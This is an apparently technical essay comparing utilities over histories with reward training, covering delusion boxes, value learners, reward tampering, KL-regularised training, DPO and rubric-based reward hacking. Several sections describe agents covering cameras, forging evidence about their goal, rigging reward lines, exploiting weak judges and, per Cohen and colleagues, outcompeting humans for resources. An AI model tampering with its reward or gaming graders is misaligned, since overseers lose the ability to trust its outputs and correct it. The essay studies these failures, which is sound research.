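This is the expected utility of the world given h. Multiplying Û(h) by the probability of h under π, which is π(h) · Σ P(w) w(h), gives the terms of J(π) for that history. So J(π) is the expected value of Û, and the conversion is lossless. It works because Û does not depend on π. Given the history so far, the probability of each action is the same in every world, so it cancels from the fraction.

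If the history left out the actions, the policy's action probabilities would not cancel. Suppose the robot covers the camera with probability c and otherwise locks the door. When the picture shows the diamond, the probability that it is really there is 1 for c = 0, about 0.74 for c = ½, and 0.5 for c = 1, so the same picture would need a different utility for each of these policies.

The conversion puts the prior into Û, so Û is correct only for that prior, even though the owner's utility for diamonds doesn't depend on it. Suppose a prankster may also have put a photograph over the lens, and the designer thinks this has a probability of 0.1. After "lock, diamond", the diamond is then there with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.989, and the designer enters this number in the table. But the robot puts the chance of a prank at 0.5, so it expects to see "diamond" with probability 0.95 after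 locking the door. It scores locking at 0.95 × 0.989 = 0.94, although by its own beliefs the diamond stays with probability only 0.9. It would therefore refuse to move the diamond to a bank that keeps it safe with probability 0.92 and always reports truthfully.

### Utilities that depend on a learned model

Hibbard proposed a version of this repair for agents that must learn about their environment. The agent first spends a training period finding the most probable model of its environment. It then scores each history of actions and observations by averaging a utility over the model's hidden states, weighted by their probabilities given that history. This score has the form of a history-based reward, but the agent computes it itself. The agent then sums the scores over time with a discount.

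In Hibbard's main example, the agent must guess the position of a hidden switch. The switch copies what a visible light showed one step earlier, and the light follows a repeating pattern with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent can also overwrite its own view of the light, which amounts to having a delusion box. As long as it watches the light, it knows the switch's position. If it fakes its view, it has to rely on the pattern, which is right 99% of the time after one unseen step and becomes less reliable as unseen steps accumulate. Faking therefore lowers the agent's expected utility, and Hibbard proves that the agent will not do it.

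True observations are useful to the agent here because they help it act. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, the agent would have no use for further observations once it had an accurate model. He shows that agents of this kind avoid deluding themselves only in particular examples, and offers no general proof.

Alex Mennen suggested a related variant of AIXI in 2012, one of several precursors that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* cites. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations. A deterministic program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, including events the agent never sees. Mennen therefore defines utility as a function of the program and the actions. The agent sums U(program, actions) over all programs that fit its history, weighting each program's utility by 2^(−program length).

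By the derivation above, some utility function over histories, Û, ranks all policies the same way as Mennen's, but it can be harder to compute. A search for programs that fit a history gives a lower bound on their total weight, and the bound improves as the search finds more programs. Û is a fraction with this total in the denominator, so each new program may raise or lower the estimate of Û. The estimate still converges to the right value, but it is no longer a lower bound.

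### Finding the diamond in the model

The calculation for the diamond depended on the assumption that the agent's model contains something that corresponds to the diamond. A designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility in terms of the model. For a learned model, the designer has to describe the diamond in advance and rely on the agent to find the part of the model that fits the description. Hibbard suggests that such descriptions could include text, images, sounds or mathematics. In his toy example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". This description fails if the model contains no such variable, or more than one.

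The agent also chooses its model for how well it predicts observations, so the model may not represent what the owner values. One model might contain a stone on a pedestal and the path of light from the stone to the lens. Another might contain only a rule for which pictures follow which actions. If both predict the camera's images equally well, the second may be shorter. In that model, a description of the diamond made from photographs might match "whatever makes the lens show this image", and covering the camera would score 1 again. The repair stops the agent from counting fake evidence about the diamond, but it doesn't help if the agent takes "diamond" to mean the picture.

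Plain errors in the model may be a bigger problem than delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves trying to dry their hair.

Even if a description fits the agent's current model, it may no longer fit after the model changes. Suppose the robot first thinks of the diamond as a single object and later learns that it is a lattice of carbon atoms. It then has to decide whether a perfect synthetic copy counts, and whether a diamond still counts after someone has replaced its atoms one by one. The old utility function does not determine this, because its terms do not appear in the new model. Hibbard expects the link between an agent's descriptions and its model to change as the agent learns, but leaves the method of matching them to other research.

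*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* attributes part of the difficulty to what it calls reductive utility, the view that utility is a computable function of complete worlds described in their most basic terms. People care about diamonds and other people, and would still care about them if physicists replaced quantum fields with something else. Requiring computability also rules out some simple goals, such as a utility of 1 if somebody ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody does. However long the button has gone unpressed, a program cannot return 0, because somebody might still press it later.

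The alternative it favours comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, events have values directly and nobody needs to list complete worlds. If X and Y cannot both happen, the value of "X or Y" is the average

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The repaired utility of a history is a value of this kind. For example, the event "the robot covers the camera and sees a diamond" is worth 0.5 because the diamond is there in half of the cases. The repair starts from complete worlds and averages their utilities to get the values of events, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker start with the events.

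This makes it easier to keep a value for "the diamond is in the room" when a robot's theory of physics changes, but it does not determine the values of the new cases. Suppose the diamond's presence is worth 1, and the robot learns that the diamond comes in two varieties, "original" with probability 0.9 and "synthetic copy" with probability 0.1. Values of 1 and 1 fit the formula, but so do 1.1 and 0.1, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With the first pair, the robot would not mind if someone swapped the original for a copy, while with the second it would go to great lengths to prevent the swap. The button also remains difficult, because under some computable rules for generating events, no program can compute the probability that somebody ever presses it.

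### When the agent has to learn the goal

Dewey also proposed a value learner, for owners who cannot write down the right utility function. It has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates from its history. *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to either your home or your workplace. The drone scores each possible future by averaging the utilities that the different functions give it, weighted by the probabilities the drone would assign to those functions if that future came about.

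Those probabilities are a weak point. Suppose the two destinations are equally likely, a delivery to the right place is worth 1, and the drone succeeds 90% of the time at home and 60% at the workplace. If it asks you first, it expects to score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. If its updating rule accepts any text message as evidence, it can send itself "take it home" and score 0.9. A better rule takes into account that the drone wrote the message and leaves the probabilities at one half, so forging the message and then delivering to the home scores 0.45. As with the camera, the record of the drone's own action removes the gain from faking. A sound updating rule ensures that no action changes the average of the probabilities the drone expects to end up with.

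Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that rewards are ambiguous to an agent that learns its goal from them. When the owner sends a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the owner, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

For example, suppose the diamond robot's owner sends it a 1 each morning if the diamond is there. The robot considers two possible goals, "keep the diamond safe" and "make a 1 arrive". On an ordinary day, it achieves either both or neither. Let q be the probability it assigns to the second goal. If it can rig the line so that a 1 always arrives, and rigging leaves the diamond with a 0.5 chance of being safe, rigging has an expected score of q + 0.5(1 − q), while locking the door scores 0.9 under either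 goal. Rigging therefore scores higher when q exceeds 0.8. The robot can also test the two goals by rigging the line for one night. If the diamond disappears and a 1 still arrives, a robot that treats every 1 as a sign of success will count this as evidence against "keep the diamond safe", the goal the owner intended.

The argument assumes that the robot initially gives the second goal some probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero, and that it is willing to experiment. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists two more assumptions, that an advanced agent has a wide enough range of actions to interfere with its reward and that it can beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game. The first of these two fails for a system that can do very little, such as a chess program that only outputs moves, though internet access would give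 it many more options.

Under these assumptions, an agent that controls its reward can still improve its prospects by making an interruption less likely, and it can always do a little more to that end. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

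Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this problem and their concerns about each. A myopic agent cares only about the near future, so it places little value on long-term control of its reward. An imitator copies what people do. A quantiliser picks at random from the better actions in some trusted set, which makes any single extreme action unlikely. A risk-averse agent avoids plans that might turn out badly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from how people behave. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* also discusses the objections that the comparison with evolution shows the worry is unfounded, and that systems trained with rewards may not seek reward at all.

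### AIXI with any continuous utility

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, gives AIXI a general utility function. They point out that an owner may want a utility that users can specify separately from the rest of the agent. Their agent has the same kind of prior as AIXI, which gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. It follows the policy with the highest expected value of u, a continuous function that assigns a non-negative number to every history. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. The repaired utility for the diamond fits this definition, but a utility that depends only on the camera's picture can also fit it, so the owner still has to choose a utility that rules out faking.

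The definition has to cover finite histories as well as infinite ones, because some programs in the prior stop producing observations. A program may print three observations and then run forever without printing a fourth, and no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. The agent's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. It might give "diamond" a probability of 0.6 and "empty" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 for programs that print nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to treat the missing 0.1.

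The missing probability of 0.1 is usually interpreted as a chance of death. Death ends the interaction, and the owner has to decide what the unfinished history is worth. If "diamond" is worth 1, "empty" 0 and an unfinished history d, the expected utility is 0.6 + 0.1d.

The missing 0.1 can instead represent ignorance. Something will happen next, but those programs don't predict what. The agent then considers every way of distributing the 0.1 among the possible continuations and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. Here the expected utility lies between 0.6 and 0.7, so the agent uses 0.6. Mathematicians call this worst-case average a Choquet integral.

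The choice can reverse a decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action earns 1 per step. A risky action earns 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2.

| Policy | Death: missing steps earn 0 | Ignorance: missing steps earn at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
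| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that assumes the worst continuation takes the risk here, because even the worst continuation is better than death. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation earns nothing, so the two answers give the same result. With negative rewards, the death answer can make an agent suicidal, because ending the interaction avoids further losses. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to divide the missing probability among the programs that still make predictions.

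The ignorance answer has an advantage in computability. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the utility is continuous, and both it and the probabilities of histories are lower semicomputable, then the worst-case value of a policy and the value of the best policy are lower semicomputable too. Under the death answer this result can fail, for example when some rewards are negative.

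The new result brings little practical gain. It does not directly improve on earlier work, which had already shown that a weaker property is enough for a program to approximate AIXI in the limit. The new result can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges to the ideal agent as those limits grow, although this also depends on how powerful a proof system AIXItl uses.

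## Scoring whole transcripts in language-model training

In language-model training, a history is a transcript consisting of the prompt, everything the model writes in reply, and the output of any tools it uses. Most methods give the finished transcript one score. For a maths problem, a program checks the final answer against the known one. For an open-ended request, a second model, called a reward model, estimates how much people would like the reply. Either score is a utility over histories, and the trainers use it as a reward at the last step.

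Trainers can also score each step of the model's reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives formulas for both kinds of score. For a prompt x, reasoning steps z₁, z₂, … and a final answer y, they are

R_outcome = 1 if a checker accepts y, and 0 otherwise
R_process = r₁(x, z₁) + r₂(x, z₁, z₂) + …

The second formula is a history-based reward because each of its terms may depend on everything written so far. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines a compromise in which the grader labels only every k-th step. Because a transcript has a last step, whole-transcript scores and step scores can express the same rankings. They differ in how easily a model learns from them and in the mistakes their graders make.

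### Finding the step that mattered

If a 20-step solution ends in a wrong answer, a score of 0 shows that something went wrong but not where. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates how many more training examples a reasoning checker needs as a result. In a family of cases built so that the fault lies in one hidden step out of n, training on final-answer labels takes about n/ln n times as many examples as training on step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100.

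Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the gap is never much worse than this kind of ratio, given suitable data. A trainer who sees only total scores can fit step rewards whose totals match them, then train on those. For transcripts of H steps, the resulting error is at most proportional to H¹·⁵/√N, where N is the number of transcripts. The data must cover the states and actions that the new policy will visit. In a maze, many routes pass through the same square, so covering the squares takes far less data than covering every route. In text, the state is everything written so far, so each transcript has its own last state and the saving disappears, which makes the theorem less reassuring for language models.

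Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward. For text, a step's advantage is the change it makes to the expected final score if that policy writes the rest, so this is the reference-policy conversion again. Using the expected score itself as the step reward can favour a worse result. Suppose an easy approach always earns 0.6, and a hard one earns 1 if the last of its three steps is right and 0 otherwise. Under the reference policy, that last step is right one time in five. The expected scores after each step are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 for the easy approach, and 0.2, 0.2 and 1 for the hard one done correctly. These sum to 1.8 and 1.4, so training would favour the easy approach even though the hard one has the higher final score.

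In an early experiment, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a reward model trained on step labels was better at choosing the best of 500 maths solutions than models trained on outcomes. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the language model itself in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They rewarded a small model, with half a billion parameters, for its final answers to school maths problems, for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, or for a mixture of the two.

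| Reward | Correct answers on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| No training, answering without written reasoning | 33.1% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |

The model still received the steps-only reward as one number per transcript. The experiment therefore compared two utilities over histories, and the one that gave partial credit worked better. It did not test whether crediting each step separately helps. According to the abstract, the steps-only model also reasoned more soundly, but in a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its reasoning was valid, against 40% for the answer-only model.

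Models can learn something about individual steps from outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models judged other models' work and earned a reward only when their final verdict was correct. They still got better at locating the first wrong step. On agent tasks, their average accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller than in maths because an agent can fail by leaving something out, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

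A final-answer check gives full marks to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Step scores cost more to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if they are slightly wrong. Simply adding up step scores is also too lenient. If each correct step earns 1, a proof with nine correct steps and one fatal error earns 9 out of 10. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead learns step scores from final answers, treating a chain of reasoning as only as strong as its weakest step. For agents that work over many turns, *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) recommends using step scores only to divide the credit from the verified outcome among the steps. That seems a sensible default, since a mistake in a step score then can't turn a failure into a success.

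### A penalty that depends on the policy

Trainers often subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt x and replies y, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over replies y.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 if the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula covers both training on human preferences and training on checkable answers, which differ only in where r comes from.

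The penalty makes J a utility over policies. Suppose β = 0.5 and a prompt has two possible replies, each with a score of 1 and a reference probability of ½. A policy that always gives the same reply has J = 1 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.65, while an even mixture of the two has J = 1. As with the fair lottery for Ann's and Ben's plants, no utility over histories can rank the mixture above both replies.

The best policy under J has a simple form, and the proof takes four steps:

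1. Define π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Substitute this for r in J. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
4. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is 0 only if π = π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy.

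Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states this result for a finite set of replies that all have positive reference probability. Suppose the reference model gives a right answer and a wrong answer probability ½ each, the right one scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and β = 0.5. The right answer's weight is ½ × e² ≈ 3.69 and the wrong answer's is ½ × 1 = 0.5, so the best policy gives the right answer with probability 3.69/4.19, or about 88%.

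| Policy | Expected score | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right answer 88% of the time | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| Always the right answer | 1 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

The best policy gives the wrong answer 12% of the time, only because of the penalty. If the reference model gave the right answer only 1% of the time, the best policy would give it about 7% of the time. With a small β, the penalty hardly matters. Palandye and colleagues used a β of 0.001, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Limited training therefore probably did more than the penalty to keep their model close to the reference.

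The reference can also move, in which case the penalty mainly limits how fast the model changes. Zhang measures drift from the recent version of the model that generated the training data. If every round of training reached its optimum, two rounds with β = 0.5 would each multiply the odds of the right answer by e², raising its probability to 98%.

This formula, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is older than language models. Control theorists had derived policies of this form by 2007, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the score as evidence.

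The penalty also affects how a transcript score translates into scores for single tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value of an unfinished reply h as

V(h) = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where the reference model writes the rest. Suppose a reply can open with token a or token b, equally likely under the reference model. After a, the final score is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and after b it is always 0.5. With β = 0.5, V is 0.717 after a and 0.5 after b, and the best policy opens with a about 61% of the time, because it can favour the better ending later. Zhang shows that a common token-by-token method has a different optimum in general. That method compares the average scores under the model that generated the data. If that model is the reference, both averages here are 0.5, so a and b stay equally likely. It makes the same mistake as the short-sighted robot that assumes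 the reference policy will take over after its next action.

### Reversing the formula

Given any policy π that assigns positive probability to every reply, we can find a score for which π is best:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + C(x),

where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Putting this score into the formula for π\* cancels π_ref and gives back π. For the policy that gives the right answer 88% of the time, taking C(x) = 0 gives scores of 0.283 and −0.717. They differ by 1, as the original scores did. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) adds that multiplying r and β by the same positive factor doesn't change the best policy, so the size of a score means something only relative to β.

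With the penalty, every policy with full support is the unique optimum for some transcript score, even though it randomises. Saying that a model is optimal for some transcript score is therefore as uninformative as saying that a robot maximises some utility over histories.

The reversed formula is nevertheless useful for training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trainers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies and then train the language model to score well on it. They commonly assume that the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is

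σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A difference of 1 means that people choose the better reply about 73% of the time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replace r with the reversed formula. Both replies answer the same prompt, so C(x) cancels, and the trainer can fit the policy directly by minimising

−log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)]),

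where y₊ is the reply the person chose and y₋ the one they rejected. This removes the separate reward model and the need to generate new replies during training. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, the method did at least as well as the usual one at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation.

The method relies on people sometimes disagreeing. If everyone prefers the first of two replies, the quantity above keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so minimising it pushes the second reply's probability towards 0 for any β.

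The learned score is also a sum of one term per token, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the logarithm turns products into sums. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes these terms as a way to assign credit within a reply. The terms show where the trained model departs from the reference model, which may not be where people saw a difference between the replies.

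### What a human choice reveals

We can infer a person's goal from their choice between two pieces of behaviour only if we assume a model of how people choose. Researchers have proposed three main ones.

| Model | What the person compares |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Total reward so far |
| Regret | How much value was lost through decisions that were not the best available |
| Bootstrapped return | Total reward so far, plus the future reward the person expects |

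In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return (the total reward so far) because it has not hit anything yet, but most people would prefer the second. They also collected 1,812 choices from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, and a reward function learned under the regret model led to better policies.

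Assuming partial return can reverse a goal. Suppose the van gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. If we add 2 to each reward, the van gets 1 per step and does best by never arriving. But the difference in total reward between any two pieces of equal length stays the same, so under the partial-return model, no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions.

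People may also choose based on mistaken beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. The person therefore prefers a move to the left. A learner that knows the grid, and uses a regret-style model that assumes the person knows it too, infers a large reward on the left. The bootstrapped model explains the choice by the person's expectations, so a learner using it can recover the correct goal.

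Marklund and Van Roy prove that the bootstrapped model recovers a suitable reward function even if people choose by partial return. It also does so if they choose by regret, provided that the person and the agent both have correct beliefs. Learning with the partial-return or regret model generally fails if people choose by bootstrapped return. The result assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences.

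All three models give the same ranking of two complete replies to the same prompt, provided tools don't introduce chance. Both replies start from the same point and nothing follows either, so only the total scores differ. A person comparing finished transcripts therefore doesn't have to imagine the rest, as they would when comparing single reasoning steps or half-finished agent tasks.

Scoring whole replies brings other difficulties. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that people's preferences drift, sometimes while they label a long series of examples, and that the way options appear on screen influences their choices. A single score also has to combine qualities such as accuracy and brevity, which different people weigh differently.

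### Written rubrics

Where no program can check the answer, trainers can give a judge model a written list of criteria. An early method, Constitutional AI, used one set of principles for every prompt, while many methods from 2025 and 2026 use a separate rubric for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the standard formula

R(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the reply meets it and 0 if not. A reply that meets a criterion with weight 3 but fails one with weight 1 scores 0.75. This is again a utility over histories, but the owner can read the criteria and change them.

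When a judge model scores replies against a rubric, most of the scoring function's bits are in the judge, which the owner cannot read. The judge is part of the function because a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" has no definite value for a given reply without it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) analysed rubrics with 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. At 100 characters per criterion, one prompt's rubric takes about 21,000 bits. A judge with 120 billion parameters takes about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, even at four bits per parameter.

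A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the list of criteria omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both kinds of failure.

### Measuring how models exploit graders

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same replies with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge credited criteria that the panel rejected in 10% of its medical judgments and 20% of its science judgments. The strong judge did so in about 5% of its judgments in both fields.

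Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was unearned. A judge's error rate on ordinary replies is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on replies that a model has learned to write for it. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

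The rubric's problems remained even with a better judge. When a panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

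The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded it for being correct or avoiding faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to meeting 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is only correlational, and the researchers trained each version once. The panel also consists of models, which may make some of the same mistakes as the judges.

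In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into the judge so that they don't have to rely on a panel. They can then see directly when the model starts to exploit a bias, and test whether a monitoring agent notices the exploitation in the training logs.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares exploiting a rubric to overfitting, because the model fits one imperfect estimate of what the owner wants. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. If the criteria have equal weights and the number left out is fixed, the average score over all selections equals the full rubric's score, so any benefit must come from how the model learns. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead changes the objective by finding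 and repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.

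## The argument for specifying utility directly

Trainers who reward a language model through a grader have written down a scoring function, but the finished model does not contain that function. It contains parameters that training adjusted because the adjustments raised the scores, and in new situations its behaviour may serve some other goal. This gap is the starting point of an argument for giving agents their utility functions directly:

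1. People can state what they want from an agent as a utility over histories.
2. Training an agent on a reward does not reliably produce an agent that pursues that reward.
3. An agent built around an explicit, replaceable utility function would pursue that function.
4. People can write or learn such a function at a feasible size and with tolerable errors.
5. So people who care which goal an agent pursues should specify its utility directly and not rely on reward training to instil it.

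The conclusion compares two ways of building agents. "Tolerable" therefore only has to mean less harmful than whatever goes wrong in reward training.

### Can people state what they want?

Markov rewards have trouble expressing wishes that extend over time, such as keeping a promise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) grants that utilities over long sequences do better, since the sequence includes both the promise and the later act. A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Utility versus Reward function* gives a more drastic example, in which people in another possible world are happier than people in ours, but the only way to get there is to kill everyone and replace them. A utility that depends only on the final world favors the killing, while a utility over the whole sequence of states can rule it out.

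Tan and colleagues object that no utility function can represent some preferences. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Neither option seems better, yet they don't seem equally good. If they were equal, an extra $100 a year for moving would settle the choice, and for most people it would not. A utility function can't represent this preference because it must make U(stay) and U(move) either equal, in which case the $100 would decide, or unequal, in which case one option was already better. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences. They conclude that utility functions can only approximate what people want, and suggest alternatives such as giving each option an interval of values and leaving options unranked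 when their intervals overlap.

A robot has to do something even where its owner has no preference. For any finite list of options, the owner can assign utilities that are consistent with all the firm preferences and otherwise arbitrary, and the robot will then never choose an option the owner thinks is worse than another on the list. If the owner would rather decide such cases, the utility function can give the top score to histories in which the robot asks. A utility function over histories still can't express preferences about the policy itself, such as the wish for a fair lottery between Ann's and Ben's plants. The premise seems good enough as an approximation, and it is the least troublesome of the four.

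### What reward training instils

In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of training on rewards, the trainer lets the agent act and then changes its parameters θ by

Δθ = α · G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over steps t,

where α is a small step size, G is the return and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The return only sets how large the change is. Nothing in the formula gives the agent a representation of G, let alone a desire for it.

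Alexander Turner built a general argument on this observation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's computations mostly concern rubbish, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out what the button does. But pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in bins, so a robot that cares about putting rubbish in bins has a reason not to press it.

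Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that comes with the reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. The theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy also give little reason to expect trained agents to maximise reward, because they assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to find every source of reward. Turner compares this to a person who has to try every drug.

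Evan Hubinger and colleagues had drawn a related distinction in 2019 in their work on mesa-optimisation, which occurs when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. *Utility ≠ Reward*, a short introduction to that framework, distinguishes being optimised from optimising. Evolution optimised humans for replication, but most people do not care much about replication for its own sake. A trained agent may likewise be good at getting reward while aiming at something else.

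Turner later limited the claims in his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, in which the agent does not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. An agent that learns to predict its rewards and searches for plans with a high predicted total is looking for reward, or for what it predicts to be reward. Turner also said that he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. Such a model has learned about rewards and graders from text before it receives any reward, so training can strengthen the thought "this will score well" from the start.

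### Two experiments and a theorem

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to walk to a coloured shape in a maze. An agent received +1 for reaching its goal, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on only one goal, and the other 96 trained on two in sequence. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes with two objects, trying all 276 pairs of 24 objects, although the training had not specified how to choose between two objects.

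The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), the formula that trainers use for human choices between replies. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. But the reward had not determined the agents' goals. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, training on them in the opposite order could change the outcome considerably.

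*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose an agent pursuing a proxy goal earns as much as one pursuing the intended goal in 99% of the training mazes, and 0 instead of 1 in the rest. Its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, so training that only approximately maximises the average may stop there. The paper proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the best return available in a maze minus the return the agent gets. The proxy's largest regret is 1, however rare the mazes where it fails. This works only if at least one training maze separates the two goals, so somebody still has to anticipate the difference or generate such a maze by luck.

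For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examines intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. An agent that wants the intended result and an agent that wants the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader approves of the intended result. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

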